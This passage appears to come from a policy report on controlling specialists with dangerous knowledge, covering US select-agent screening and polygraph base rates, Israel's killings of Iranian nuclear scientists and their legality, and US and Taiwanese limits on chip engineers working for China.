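Before 2001, federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the government calls select agents, mainly covered shipping. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses these agents. Each person who wants unescorted access must now pass a Security Risk Assessment by the FBI.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, described the screening process in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). Applicants gave fingerprints and answered questions about crime, drugs, mental health and military discharge. The FBI then searched criminal, terrorism and immigration databases. The law barred, among others, fugitives, illegal drug users, people convicted of crimes punishable by more than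 a year in prison, and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Approval lasted five years, but the FBI received an automatic notice if an approved person was arrested, and it had begun to recheck names about every six months.

The assessment would probably have missed most of what was in Ivins's medical file. Its mental health bar covers people whom an authority has formally found mentally unfit or committed to an institution, but not those who seek treatment voluntarily, as the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains. This limit is sensible because scientists might otherwise avoid seeing a doctor for fear of losing their careers.

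By 2009 the FBI process had led to 192 rejections among 31,349 applications, about 0.6 per cent. The low rate may mean laboratories were already turning unsuitable people away, or that the check was too weak to find them. The National Research Council pointed out that nobody could tell which, because the number of dangerous applicants was unknown.

Fifty-eight of the rejected applicants appealed, and 22 won. An appeal could only correct factual errors, so about one rejection in nine seems to have resulted from a mistake in the records. People with an old conviction could not argue that it no longer mattered, because disqualification was automatic and permanent. The National Research Council recommended letting them explain the circumstances, as applicants for ordinary security clearances can.

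### The argument over a national programme

In May 2009 NSABB advised the government not to impose a single reliability programme on all laboratories with select agents. It had looked for evidence that the usual tests identify dangerous insiders, and found little.

Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board thought that detecting malicious intent with them would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Credit checks are supposed to reveal who might take a bribe, but laboratory staff range from graduate students with heavy loans to tenured professors, so no level of debt distinguishes risky staff from safe ones. Full security clearances take months and would deter academics. Medical examinations are useful for safety, for example to check that someone can work in a respirator, but the board found no evidence that they protect against insider threats.

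Research on American spies gives another reason to doubt credit checks. The National Research Council cites a study of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Money was the only motive for 74 per cent of those who began in the 1980s, but for only 7 per cent (one person) of those who began after 1990. With so few cases, the size of the drop is imprecise, but divided loyalties had clearly become a more common motive.

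NSABB also argued that pathogens differ from bombs. Most select agents occur in nature, so a terrorist might collect one from soil or a sick animal without going near a laboratory. Pathogens also grow, so a thief needs only a tiny sample, and an inventory cannot reveal its loss as it would a missing warhead. Nearly all the research is unclassified, and much of it takes place in universities, where people are used to sharing materials with colleagues abroad. The board feared that strict screening would push talented young scientists into other fields and move the work to countries with weaker rules. Fewer people would then work on vaccines, and the researchers who stayed might become isolated, which could make an insider attack more likely.

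These are reasonable fears, but the board had little evidence for them either. Most of its members were scientists, and some led the kind of institution that would have had to run the programme. The board also gave its advice without a briefing on what the Ivins investigation had found about personnel reliability, and nearly two years before the behavioural panel reported. That panel's findings suggest that at least one of the measures the board doubted, a thorough review of medical history, would have revealed something important about Ivins.

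The board wanted the FBI to make its six-monthly checks permanent and to exclude suspected domestic terrorists as well as international ones. It also wanted the government to shorten the list of select agents or group the agents by how dangerous they were, because the same controls applied to all of them.

The government took up the last idea. In October 2012 it placed the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, in a group called Tier 1. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. It must also give staff a way to report concerns about themselves and one another. FBI approval now lasts at most three years instead of five. Graded checks like these put the heaviest burden on the fewest people, and some people also propose them for staff at AI companies.

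This was a compromise between the nuclear model and the board's advice. Everyone with access to a select agent faces the FBI check, while laboratories with Tier 1 agents also run their own suitability programmes and largely choose their own methods. The arrangement was still in force in 2025, and the government had not created a unified national programme. Leaving the methods to laboratories allows a careless one to satisfy the rule on paper without screening its staff properly.

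### Ten spies among 10,000

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) uses an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, including ten spies, to illustrate an arithmetic problem that even a well-run laboratory faces.

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one picked a spy and a loyal employee at random, the spy would have the more suspicious result nine times out of ten. The committee thought real screening would be less accurate. The agency has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure, and the table compares a low threshold, which fails many people, with a high one, which fails few.

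| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,245 |

The loose threshold catches eight of the ten spies, but it also fails 16 per cent of the 9,990 loyal employees, so nearly all of the 1,606 people who fail are loyal. An agency that dismissed everyone who failed would lose about 200 loyal people for each spy it removed. If it investigated them all instead, it would still need another way to identify the eight spies.

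With the strict threshold, almost all the loyal staff pass, but so do eight spies. A pass therefore gives very little reassurance, since it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how accurate a test would have to be. Before the test, the odds that an employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A failed test multiplies these odds by the share of spies who fail divided by the share of loyal employees who fail. For the loose threshold, that is 80 per cent divided by 16 per cent, or 5, which raises the odds to about 1 to 200. For even odds, the multiplier would have to be 999, so a test that caught 80 per cent of spies could fail only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees.

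The polygraph is far less accurate than that. The National Research Council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies in which examiners asked about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening is harder because its questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, are vague, and honest people may worry about their answers. Anxiety alone can produce the responses that examiners look for. Trained spies, who have the most reason to practise, might learn to control those responses.

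The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening their staff. It accepted that the test might still deter some people from spying and frighten others into confessing, as long as they believe it works. But managers who also believe it works may relax their other precautions, which is dangerous because most spies would pass the test under the strict threshold.

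The same arithmetic applies to other tests whenever the offence is rare. Honesty questionnaires predict theft and absenteeism fairly well, according to the National Research Council, but no research links them to the kind of betrayal that worries governments. Its review of research on terrorists also found that they are no more likely than other people to be mentally ill. Screening for disturbed personalities might have identified Ivins, but it would miss a calm and committed member of a terrorist group.

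### Fewer people with access, and colleagues who speak up

Testing fewer people reduces false alarms. In 2006 and 2007 the US Energy Department cut the number of employees subject to polygraphs from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. A test that wrongly flags 16 per cent of loyal people would produce about 3,200 false alarms among 20,000 employees but 400 among 2,500, which is few enough for the department to investigate. Giving fewer people access to secrets or pathogens helps even more, because it also removes some opportunities for spies whom the test would have missed.

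A laboratory can also limit what each person can do alone. At NSABB's public meeting in 2009, people from institutions that had tried a two-person rule said it used a lot of staff time, and others thought small laboratories could not manage it. Those are good arguments against applying the rule to every select agent, but they are weaker for a large stock of purified anthrax, which few laboratories need and which saves a thief the difficult work of making it. A second person cannot see everything that happens in a test tube, but the rule would at least require someone else to be in the room when a scientist works with the stock at night.

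Colleagues can also notice changes that a check every few years would miss. The National Research Council found that people who attack or betray their own organisations rarely act on impulse, and that many give signs beforehand. But most of this evidence comes from looking back at people who did something terrible. Many others drink too much, make alarming jokes or fall out with their colleagues and never harm anyone, so peer reports also produce false alarms.

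Reports from colleagues have an advantage over the polygraph because the response can be mild. A supervisor can talk to the person, suggest a doctor or move them to other work for a month. If the report was mistaken, a scarce specialist loses a few weeks rather than a career. The National Research Council describes how the American pilots' union handles such reports. Pilots who worry about a colleague can go to a union committee of trained volunteers, which is independent of the airline and keeps no written records. The committee can refer the colleague to a mental health professional. Airlines support the arrangement, partly because it saves them money.

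Peer reporting works only if people trust it. Junior scientists may not dare to report the professor who decides their future, so NSABB recommended telling everyone at the outset whom to approach about a senior colleague. Frits Veerman lost his job at the Dutch centrifuge laboratory after reporting A. Q. Khan, and such treatment is likely to deter other employees from reporting. The pilots' model of confidential help suits a colleague who is drinking or depressed, but someone who suspects theft needs to tell a person who can cut off access to the pathogens.

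Supervisors can also use ordinary records to decide when to ask a scientist about their work. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents* include a chart of the night hours Ivins spent in the laboratory, which investigators relied on after the attacks. Scientists often have innocent reasons to work late, so an unusual week does not prove wrongdoing. But a supervisor who had looked at those hours in September 2001 could have asked him what he was working on.

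## The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

Most controls on specialists need the cooperation of an employer or a government. Western donors could pay Soviet weapons scientists only because Russia allowed it. Without Iran's cooperation, Israel could kill the country's nuclear scientists but could not vet them, stop them from travelling or hire more than a few of them.

The killings had precedents in Egypt and Iraq. In the early 1960s Egypt hired German engineers to build rockets, and Israeli agents sent letter bombs and threatened the engineers and their families. West Germany also offered many of them work at home. Most had left by the middle of the decade, but it is hard to say how much fear contributed. In March 1990 a gunman in Brussels killed Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer who was designing an enormous gun for Iraq. Many people suspect Israel, but nobody has stood trial.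 Iraq never finished the gun, but the project might have stopped even if Bull had lived, because British customs officers seized parts of the barrel a few weeks later. Egypt and Iraq relied on foreigners who could go home or whom nobody local could replace, whereas Iran mostly employed Iranians and had trained most of them itself.

### From single attacks to a list of a hundred

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men linked to nuclear work and wounded a fifth, the physicist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, denied any American role, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement. The campaign reportedly ended in 2013 under pressure from the United States, which was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

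In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. He had led the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons project of the early 2000s, and then founded SPND, a defence ministry research organisation that Western governments regard as its successor. Iran's foreign minister again pointed to Israel. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier killings to Israel too, and says that Israel had always left itself able to deny them.

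In June 2025 Israel stopped denying that it killed Iranian nuclear scientists. It opened a 12-day war on Iran by striking scientists' homes, and eventually named eleven it had killed, including Abbasi-Davani. An Israeli commander told Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that planners had studied about 100 scientists and chosen the most valuable.

The total number of dead is less certain. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, identifies 19. Eight of them were not on Israel's list, and the institute found no evidence linking these eight to the weapons programme, though little public information about them exists. One was the wife of a listed scientist, and another may have died because a strike hit the building next door. Avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne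 naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije* cites a report in The Telegraph that puts the total at more than 30.

The killings resumed when Israel and the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed SPND's chairman, Hossein Jabal Amelian, and a strike in late March killed its head of research, Ali Fouladvand. Salem and Shalev (2026) write in *Before winding down the war* that Israel appears to have led the attacks on scientists. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included "the ranks that could replace them". One of the dead was Mohammad Reza Kia. Salem and Shalev could find little about him except that he had written a few research papers and been a doctoral student in nuclear engineering until 2017.

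### What the dead scientists knew

Israeli intelligence officials considered the scientists the most important targets of June 2025, because Iran could replace commanders and equipment sooner than it could replace the scientists' knowledge (The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia*). The eleven scientists on Israel's list had an average age of 60, and at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once. Four knew about neutron initiators, the devices that start a bomb's chain reaction, and four knew about the instruments used to test weapon components.

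The Institute for Science and International Security argues that Iran lost management experience as well as technical skill. It reasons that probably only a few people in such a secretive programme knew how all the parts were meant to work together. This inference is plausible, since compartmentalisation is meant to guard against spies by keeping most staff from seeing the whole design. It also makes a programme easier to damage by killing the few people who have seen it.

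American bomb designers needed up to ten years to train a successor, working side by side. Iran's veterans had less to teach, because they had never finished or tested a bomb. They had also had two decades to teach it. Ten of the eleven held university posts, and some had supervised dozens of theses.

Iran's scientists planned how to preserve their expertise in 2003, when their leaders ordered them to shrink the Amad Plan and hide what remained. Memoranda that Israel later took from an Iranian archive show them dividing the work into a secret part and an open part that could pass as ordinary research. The physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi wanted a written record of everything the project had done, and his colleague Masoud Alimohammadi warned against losing good staff. Attackers killed Alimohammadi in 2010. In the 2025 war, Israel killed Tehranchi and destroyed a copy of the archive, targeting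 the written knowledge as well as the people who could explain it.

Iranian officials insist that none of this matters. Ali Larijani, who ran Iran's national security council until Israel killed him in March 2026, told Frontline that nobody can take a discovery away. He compared Iran to an inventor whose machine has been stolen but who knows how to build another. That is a good answer to the bombing of factories, but not to the killing of scientists, because it assumes the inventor is still alive. Tehranchi's brother argued more convincingly that the knowledge survives in other scientists and in students.

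How many replacements Iran has depends on what they need to know. One Iranian official said hundreds of nuclear scientists could replace the dead, and more than 200 experts helped draw up a national nuclear plan in the 1990s. Most of the roughly 100 people on Israel's original list survived the June war. But an engineer who can run a reactor has not necessarily worked on a warhead, and nobody outside Iran knows how many of the survivors have.

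Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, told Frontline that the killings had "zero impact" because the dead were university lecturers. Iran denies having a weapons programme, so he could hardly have admitted that the killings had set one back. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, was more believable when he said that others could fill their places but that it would take time.

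### Estimates of the delay

Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said in June 2025 that the loss of the whole group had set the programme back by "quite a number of years", according to Dawn. Nearly every other estimate covers the bombing as well as the killings. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported that early intelligence assessments suggested a delay of only months. Officials from Israel, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later told Mekhennet and colleagues that the delay was probably years. In November 2026 Ephraim Asculai, who spent four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, said that Iran still had all the people and knowledge it needed. He was not certain that the military damage would delay it by more than another two or three years (Israel National News, *The threat from Isfahan*).

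Before the June 2025 war, the CIA thought that Iran could build a crude nuclear device in about six months if its leaders decided to. In April 2026 Nicole Grajewski, a political scientist in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that a rapid effort might take one to two years once the fighting stopped. These estimates imply a delay of roughly six to eighteen months, but they come from different analysts, who may have had different bombs in mind.

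Even that cannot all be due to the killings, because delays to different parts of a project can overlap. By March 2026 Iran had not rebuilt the bombed plant at Isfahan that turned enriched uranium into the metal a bomb requires. Suppose a new plant would take three years and training new weapon designers two. Iran would then wait three years, just as it would have if every designer had lived. The killings lengthen the wait only if people are harder to replace than buildings. Israeli officials believe they are, and they may be right about a warhead that fits on a missile.

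Grajewski, however, was describing a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. This design does not use the precisely timed explosives in which several of the dead scientists had specialised. Their deaths would therefore hinder work on a sophisticated weapon more than on a crude one.

The earlier killings did little to slow enrichment. Abbasi-Davani recovered from the attack in 2010 and ran Iran's atomic energy agency from 2011 to 2013. By the time Israel killed him, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Killing a few scientists could not do much to slow the programme, because enrichment relies on many technicians doing established work and Iran had sped it up for political reasons after President Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement.

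### Guards, deputies and an execution

After June 2025, Iran moved most of its surviving nuclear scientists out of their homes and into guarded houses in Tehran or on the northern coast, an Iranian official told The Telegraph. It also took them out of university teaching and replaced them with people with no connection to the nuclear programme. Israeli experts said that each key scientist had at least one deputy and that they worked in groups of two or three.

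These measures partly work against each other. Deputies preserve skill because they learn it on the job, but a professor in hiding cannot train new students. Iran had found recruits for its secret work through open university research, so protecting its remaining experts may leave it with fewer people to succeed them.

Iran has lost at least one more specialist to its own fear of informers. After the war, it hanged Rouzbeh Vadi, who had worked at one of its most sensitive nuclear sites, on charges of giving Israel information that helped it kill his colleagues. The charge may be true, since Israel does recruit Iranians, but Iran's earlier investigations give reason for doubt. Iran arrested a number of people over the killings of 2010 to 2012 and executed one of them, whose confession Western intelligence officials reportedly considered genuine. Another, Maziyar Ebrahimi, also confessed, but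 the authorities later cleared him, and he told the BBC that they had tortured him.

Israel and the United States have tried to encourage this distrust. During the June war, Israel sent threats over social media to far more scientists than it attacked, and offered rewards to informants. In November 2026, the US military offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and "associated personnel" (The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*). Iran asked the United Nations to condemn the offer.

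It is hard to tell whether fear keeps people out of weapons work. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, thinks fear may make successors less willing to take part (Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*). Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, told The Telegraph that the survivors had seen what happened to their colleagues and were as determined as before.

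Israel's own account of what followed supports Citrinowicz. Its military says a group of scientists kept working in secret after the June war at Minzadehei, an underground site near Tehran, and that it tracked them there and bombed the site in March 2026. The Times of Israel's *Satellite photos show ‘significant’ renewed activity at Iranian nuclear site* (2026) reported that cars and trucks were coming and going again by that autumn, though the satellite images cannot show who was inside or what they were doing.

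International inspectors might have found out, but Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites since June 2025. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in November 2026 that Iran had given no information about its declared nuclear material in that time. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)). Iran did not mention the killings, so they may have had little to do with its decision. But the killings were part of wars that have left outsiders knowing less about Iran's programme than before.

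Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association has warned that if Iran's government collapsed, its scientists might sell their expertise abroad, as Western governments feared Russian scientists would in the 1990s. Scientists who expect to be killed if they stay in Iran would have a stronger motive to leave than Russia's unpaid engineers had.

### Is a weapons scientist a civilian?

In an armed conflict, each side may attack the other's soldiers at any time, but may deliberately attack civilians only while they are taking a direct part in the hostilities. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 set three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely either to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side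 at the other's expense.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor who took part in the meetings behind that guidance, applied it to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He thinks that anyone knowingly building a nuclear weapon easily meets the conditions on harm and purpose, because an enemy would have to fight a nuclear-armed state more cautiously even if that state never used the bomb. In his view, a researcher whose findings merely happen to be useful to the project would not meet those conditions.

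The dispute is mainly about how directly a person's work must cause harm. The Red Cross holds that the harm must follow in a single step, which protects people who design weapons as well as workers in munitions factories. Schmitt and other experts with military experience had rejected this requirement for people who assembled roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Red Cross itself recorded in a footnote that some experts had doubts about extreme cases in which one civilian's knowledge might decide a war, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. Schmitt would ask how critical the person's work is. He leans towards considering the June 2025 attacks lawful but says he lacks the facts to be sure.

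Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann reach the opposite conclusion in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025). They argue that weapons scientists remain civilians, a view they say most academic experts share, and that killing them deliberately is a war crime. Their deaths could be lawful only as a side effect of an attack on a military target, and only if the loss of civilian life was not excessive. They treat Fakhrizadeh separately because he did his research as a member of the armed forces or a similar body, which they could not confirm for the scientists killed in 2025.

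An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* defends the attacks on the ground that SPND's scientists had exceptional expertise and were using it to deploy nuclear weapons against Israel. The public evidence does not show this. The CIA believed SPND's researchers were looking for quicker ways to build a bomb, but neither it nor Israel's Mossad thought that Iran had started building one, and the supreme leader would first have had to lift his religious ban on nuclear weapons. Because so many decisions remained, it is difficult to call the scientists' contribution direct, unless Israel has unpublished evidence.

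The killings before 2025 are even harder to defend legally. Unless Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, the ordinary human-rights ban on arbitrary killing applied, and the argument about direct participation in hostilities is irrelevant.

The moral case for the killings is that a nuclear weapon could kill far more people than a few targeted strikes, and that someone who chooses to build one accepts a risk that his neighbours do not. Schmitt argues that a broad definition of direct participation in hostilities protects civilians in the long run by giving them a reason to stay out of military work.

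However, the strikes also killed neighbours. Mekhennet and colleagues verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the June 2025 strikes. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below Tehranchi, lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. He told Frontline that he had known Tehranchi as a physicist who ran a university. Another strike missed the engineer Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber but killed his 17-year-old son. Eleven days later, Israel killed Saber at a relative's home, where a resident said he had gone to mourn his son. That attack also killed 15 civilians.

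No one can correct a mistaken killing, either. American laboratory workers who failed the FBI's check could appeal, but a scientist on a target list never sees the evidence against him. Mistakes become more likely when the list includes possible replacements, because the attacker must then guess what people will do in the future. Schmitt's incentive also stops working if training alone makes someone a target, because a young physicist can't then save himself by refusing weapons work.

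## Limits on chip engineers working for China

Chip engineers mostly work for private companies that make civilian products and compete openly for staff, whereas Iran's weapons scientists worked for the state on a secret project. Chip engineers earn high salaries, move between firms and countries, and seldom need a security clearance to learn their trade. In these ways they resemble AI researchers much more than bomb designers do. A government that wants to keep them from working for a rival has to interfere with otherwise ordinary job changes.

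According to Caixin Global (2026), Gerald Yin spent two decades in Silicon Valley, where he held senior posts at companies that make chipmaking machines. In 2004 he founded a competitor, AMEC, in Shanghai. His former employer Applied Materials sued him and AMEC in 2007, alleging theft of trade secrets, but settled after two and a half years, and AMEC stayed in business in China.

### Why a chip factory needs experienced engineers

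A chip factory builds circuits on a disc of silicon in hundreds of steps. Process engineers work out the recipe for each step, including temperature, gases and timing, and equipment engineers keep the machines accurate enough to follow it. Liu (2025), in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*, describes constant adjustment, maintenance and updating of machines that etch tens of billions of transistors on to a single chip. Engineers measure their success by the yield, the share of chips on each disc that work. Two factories with the same machines can have very different yields, because much of the skill is tacit.

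Many equipment engineers work for the companies that make the machines and visit the factories that buy them. Chip factories run day and night, so they lose output whenever a machine stops. eeNews Europe expected that withdrawing the engineers who support lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, would significantly hurt Chinese production. A government can therefore try to control both the engineers Chinese chipmakers employ and those foreign toolmakers send.

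### The American rule of October 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rule also required any "US person" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even when the equipment was foreign and American export law did not otherwise cover it. US persons include US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and people of any nationality who are in the United States. Unlike deemed-export law, which limits what foreigners can learn in America, this rule limits what US persons can do for China.

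The Bureau based the rule on older powers over weapons. American law already stopped US persons from helping foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but generally only if they knew that they were doing so. The Bureau argued that China had mixed its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that an engineer often could not tell where a chip would end up. It therefore required a licence for work on the most advanced chips, whether or not the engineer knew of any military use. For processors, this meant roughly the 14- and 16-nanometre generations and anything newer. (The labels no longer measure anything in particular, but a smaller number means a more advanced chip.)

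The Bureau said it would normally refuse a licence unless the factory belonged to an American or allied company. It expected the main provision to produce five extra applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new controls on advanced chips and computers. Few people apply for a licence they expect the government to refuse, so the rule worked much like a ban for Americans at Chinese chipmakers.

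### What counts as support

For weapons, support includes any employment that someone knows may help the programme. The Bureau chose a narrower meaning for chips, now set out in *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. An American needs a licence to deliver a controlled item to an advanced Chinese factory, authorise the delivery, or install, maintain or repair the item there. Items include software and technical information as well as machines, so handing over a secret recipe can require a licence. Published research and clerical work, such as arranging freight or preparing invoices, do not.

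An American can therefore hold some jobs at a Chinese chipmaker without breaking the rule. But the distinction is hard to apply to an experienced engineer, who may repair a machine and give general advice on the same day. One public commenter was unsure whether the rule applied to ordinary employment at an advanced factory. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that the agency's narrower guidance covered everything the chip provisions restricted. By then many companies had acted on the broader reading.

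### Who stopped work

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Within days of the announcement, it told its American staff to stop serving any Chinese customers while it worked out which factories the rule covered. Whalen's *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* reports that the order also applied to foreign staff living in the United States. Pan, Cao and Qu's *Tech war* reports that two American toolmakers, Lam Research and KLA, withdrew engineers from YMTC, China's leading maker of memory chips.

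The Chinese companies YMTC and Naura, a toolmaker, also reportedly stood down their American workers, Cao wrote in the South China Morning Post. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a US passport, had resigned shortly before the announcement. Two people told reporters that he left because of American pressure on the company, according to Fudzilla, a technology news site. The trade publication Evertiq gives an estimate of 43 Americans in top executive posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and many more worked as engineers. Most were of Chinese origin, and some now had to choose between their job and their US citizenship.

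American directors resigned from AMEC's board, according to the South China Morning Post. Two other US citizens gave up their positions as core technical staff, but Shen reported in the same newspaper that they remained employees. Yin stayed in charge and gave up his American citizenship instead. Zhang (2025) reported that the company disclosed this in April 2025 without explaining why. If he did it because of the rule, the United States lost a citizen and China kept a specialist, much as China had gained Qian Xuesen in 1955.

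The American measures did little harm to ASML. The company expected them to affect about 5 per cent of its order backlog, and it could still ship less advanced machines to China from Europe, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). A Chinese factory that lost an American engineer could sometimes use a Dutch or Japanese one instead.

Martijn Rasser, a technology policy expert in Washington, told Whalen that the rule would erode China's chipmaking abilities over time. Nobody has properly tested that prediction, because foreign help never stopped. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, still do so. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields would fall within 12 to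 18 months. If so, whether a toolmaker services the machines at all matters far more than the nationality of the engineers it sends.

### Narrower for people, perhaps wider for companies

In October 2023 the Bureau exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or an allied country, unless a Chinese company owns a majority stake in the employer. The rule therefore does not stop an American at ASML from repairing a machine in an advanced Chinese factory, but it does stop an American whom the factory employs directly.

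The distinction makes some sense, because ASML wants to keep its methods secret and can reassign its engineers, whereas an engineer on a Chinese company's staff teaches colleagues every day. Without the exemption, Americans at allied firms would also have lost work for no clear benefit, since a Dutch colleague could do the same repair. The rule was still in force in August 2026, and the government's default was still to refuse a licence to support a Chinese company's advanced factory.

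The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would press two US allies, the Netherlands and Japan, to ban their companies, too, from servicing machines in China's advanced factories. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November as a breach of Dutch sovereignty. In early December, Congress had yet to decide whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

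A servicing ban would hurt Chinese factories more than the 2022 rule did, but it could also free specialists to work for Chinese companies. A pseudonymous lithography expert quoted in the same article thinks a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff and take its machines apart to learn from them. ASML's engineers in China would have little work left, so they would be easier to recruit.

### Liang Mong-song leaves TSMC

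Taiwan's problem is different because it trains many of the engineers rivals want. Its largest company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Liang Mong-song helped develop several generations of them before he left TSMC in 2009. He taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, then joined Samsung in 2011, after his non-compete agreement with TSMC expired.

TSMC sued Liang, citing a comparison of the two companies' chips that found Samsung's technology becoming more like TSMC's. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. The ruling was strong because it kept an engineer from a competitor after his non-compete agreement had expired, but it came late, when Liang had already been at Samsung for four years. Early in 2015 Samsung had begun mass production of 14-nanometre chips, some months before TSMC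 began producing its equivalent.

The order applied only to Samsung and soon expired. In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which was struggling with 28-nanometre chips. SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips by the end of 2019, and in 2022 outside analysts identified a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Liang offered to resign in 2020, though he stayed, and wrote in his resignation letter that he and a team of more than 2,000 engineers had done in about three years what normally takes ten or more.

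Liang had reason to exaggerate in a letter about how badly his employer was treating him, but the timing supports his account to some extent. Two companies caught up quickly after he arrived. However, both also had a great deal of money and thousands of other engineers, and a company about to invest heavily in a new generation of chip technology is also likely to look for someone like Liang. He probably saved SMIC years by knowing which approaches would fail, but he could not have done so without the team or the foreign machines it used.

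### Taiwan's law on core technologies

In May 2022 Taiwan's legislature made it a crime to obtain trade secrets about "national core key technologies" for China or any other foreign country by theft, fraud, coercion or unauthorised copying. Offenders face 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about US$3 million), according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). Chung reported in *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison* that these provisions took effect only in 2023, after the government published a list of 22 such technologies.

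A second amendment passed that day requires some people who work on core technologies to get permission before travelling to China. According to the Taipei Times (2022), the draft covered work that the government had commissioned, subsidised or invested in, and the requirement lasted for three years after a person left the job. The Soviet Union had imposed a similar waiting period on its captured German scientists. In 2021 the Economic Democracy Union, a campaign group, had argued that the proposal covered too few people to stop the theft of trade secrets (Taipei Times, 2021).

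The maximum fine for travelling without permission is NT$10 million (about US$350,000 at the time), the Taipei Times reported. China's recruitment drive for chip experts abroad offered signing bonuses starting at US$420,000 to US$700,000, so an engineer who had decided to move could pay the fine from the bonus and have money left over. The fine is more likely to deter someone considering a short visit to meet a recruiter, or a retired engineer who wants to keep living in Taiwan. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but prosecutors have to prove that someone misused a secret, and an engineer who takes only skill and judgement to a new employer may not have misused one.

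### The 2-nanometre case

The best-known prosecution so far did not involve China. Chen Li-ming, who had worked on yields at TSMC, joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron already supplied TSMC and wanted to sell it more machines for its newest chips. From the second half of 2023, Chen repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for confidential information about its 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said the information, some of it photographed, was meant to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case*, 2026).

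TSMC found irregularities during an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that prosecutors arrested six people and that Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee of its Taipei unit. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the technology had reached anyone else. Investigators later found more TSMC secrets in the Taipei unit's cloud storage.

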